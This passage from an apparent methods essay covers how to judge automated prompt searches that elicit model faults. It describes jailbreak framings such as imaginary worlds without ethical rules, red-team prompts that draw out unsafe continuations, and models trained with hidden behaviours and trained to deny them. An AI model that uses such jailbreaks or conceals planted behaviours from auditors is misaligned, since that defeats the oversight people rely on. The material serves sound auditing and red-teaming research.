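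Even where the assumptions hold, the prompts in the proof consist of the bad behaviour itself. If a model reads four rude sentences and writes a fifth, the rudeness came largely from the prompt. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful about matches from long, unrestricted prompts, because a search could find such matches for almost any behaviour that appeared in the training data.

A later theory excludes this kind of prompt. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker may change the query, for instance by adding an imaginary world without ethical rules, but must keep the concept. They conclude that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks, but this depends heavily on their assumption that training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs.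 The restriction is the useful part for a tester, because a prompt that keeps the original request can't succeed by asking for something else.

### Limits on length and likelihood

A limit on prompt length makes a match more informative. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a shorter prompt carries less evidence for the bad component, and Bhargava and colleagues proved that a shorter prompt can't move the output of a self-attention layer as far. But a length limit doesn't exclude short instructions such as "Answer yes or no at random", which is only six words.

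A searcher can also favour prompts that people are likely to write. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, train one language model to add text to harmless Reddit conversations so that a second model continues them with something unsafe. The reward has a term for the harmfulness of the continuation, a term for the harmfulness of the added text and continuation together, and

$$\gamma\,\frac{\log P(\text{added text} \mid \text{conversation})}{\text{length of added text}},$$

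where $P$ is the tested model's own probability and $\gamma$ here is a weight that the researchers choose.

The added text led to unsafe continuations in 22% to 75.8% of cases, depending on the models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, with text that was about twice as likely under the model. Training for harm alone made the added text less likely, so the likelihood term affects what the search finds. Hardy and colleagues used the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, for both the reward and the final count, so some of the successes may be classifier errors.

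A high likelihood makes it more plausible that a real user would write the prompt. It doesn't show that the behaviour came from the model, because people often write plain instructions.

### Controls for supplied behaviour

One control is to run the same search on an unrelated target. Suppose a search raises compliance with a harmful request from 1% to 50%. If the same search can also raise the share of answers that mention trains from 1% to 50%, the first result may show only that the search can produce almost any behaviour. The unrelated behaviour should start at a similar rate, and both searches should use the same amount of computation.

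Rauba and colleagues test models by editing medical prompts. A change to a patient's name shouldn't alter the recommendation, while a change that moves the patient into a different risk group should. They can then measure how often a model's answers shift in each case. Which model looks best depends on how many unwanted shifts the tester accepts. Phi-3 came first when the limit was 1%, and Mistral 7B when it was 5%.

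Another control is to give the same prompt to a model without the suspected fault. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies models trained so that two behaviours become linked. The researchers prompted each model to show the first behaviour, without mentioning anything related to the second. The second behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the model. It never appeared when they gave the same prompts to the model that hadn't received this training, so it must have come from the training.

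*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a less clear-cut case, in which models were trained on insecure code with a system prompt telling them to be malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the trained models almost never showed the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. "You are evil" easily brought it out, but that prompt also asks for bad behaviour, so a tester would need to know how a model without this training responds to it. The misbehaviour also appeared to some degree after "You write insecure code" and even after "You write secure code". The response to the last prompt is the best evidence of something hidden in the model, because nothing in that prompt asks for misbehaviour.

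A deployed model may not have a good control. An earlier version or a competitor's model differs in many ways besides the suspected fault, so a difference in rates doesn't isolate the cause.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also test a search method on models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that describe it. The team then trained all of them not to admit to the behaviour.

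An investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Every investigator could chat with the model, and most also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Choosing the start of the answer, having the model write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5 to 35.0 |
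| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Choosing the start of the answer, with help | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with help | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue plain text, with help | 58.0 |

"With help" means another model wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool and ran them all. This greatly improved the results, partly because agents used the tools poorly on their own. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

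The results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. With help, plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. So a tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may fail on another.

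None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench optimises an input towards a target distribution, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such a search would find hidden behaviours. A test of such a search would need a way to choose the target. A searcher who suspects favouritism towards Anthropic staff could aim for a high rate of praise, but would already have guessed part of the answer. Searching instead for inputs where the model's output distribution differs most from the original Llama model's requires no such guess. The test should also include models with no planted behaviour, because AuditBench's scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

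### Editing one detail at a time

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, study behaviours that nobody planted. They sample 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and use a language model to look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes how often the behaviour occurs.

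In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names don't affect what the code does, so the prompt wasn't an instruction to give the wrong answer. The model evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

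To build a set of test questions, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15, and they exclude the cases in between. With 30 answers per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never appear to move the rate by 50. They also exclude edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift with any rewording, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna.

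Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help another model predict the effect of an edit. None of the three tools helped, although similar tools had helped find planted behaviours in earlier studies. They suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and the tools rarely reveal how it leads to the behaviour. Success on planted behaviours would therefore be only moderate evidence that a distribution-level search finds natural ones.

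The same kind of edit could check the results of a distribution-matching search, though the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues don't include one either. A tester could remove or reword one part of the winning prompt at a time and sample new answers. If the behaviour becomes less frequent only when the tester removes a phrase that asks for it, the prompt supplied the behaviour. If it becomes less frequent after a change that shouldn't matter, as with the parameter names, it is more likely to be a fault in the model. For bias, the natural edit is to change only the group that the prompt names.

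### What a credible report should state

- the target, the reason for choosing it, the model version and the sampling settings
- how many inputs the search tried, and the winner's rate on fresh answers, with a confidence interval
- which judge guided the search, which one scored the result, and how often people agreed with the final labels for the winning input
- the full text of the winning input, its likelihood, and the rate for the plain request it started from
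- what the same search achieved on an unrelated target and, if possible, how a model without the suspected fault responds to the winning input
- which small edits to the input remove the behaviour
- for a failed search, whether the same method can reach a target that a known prompt produces
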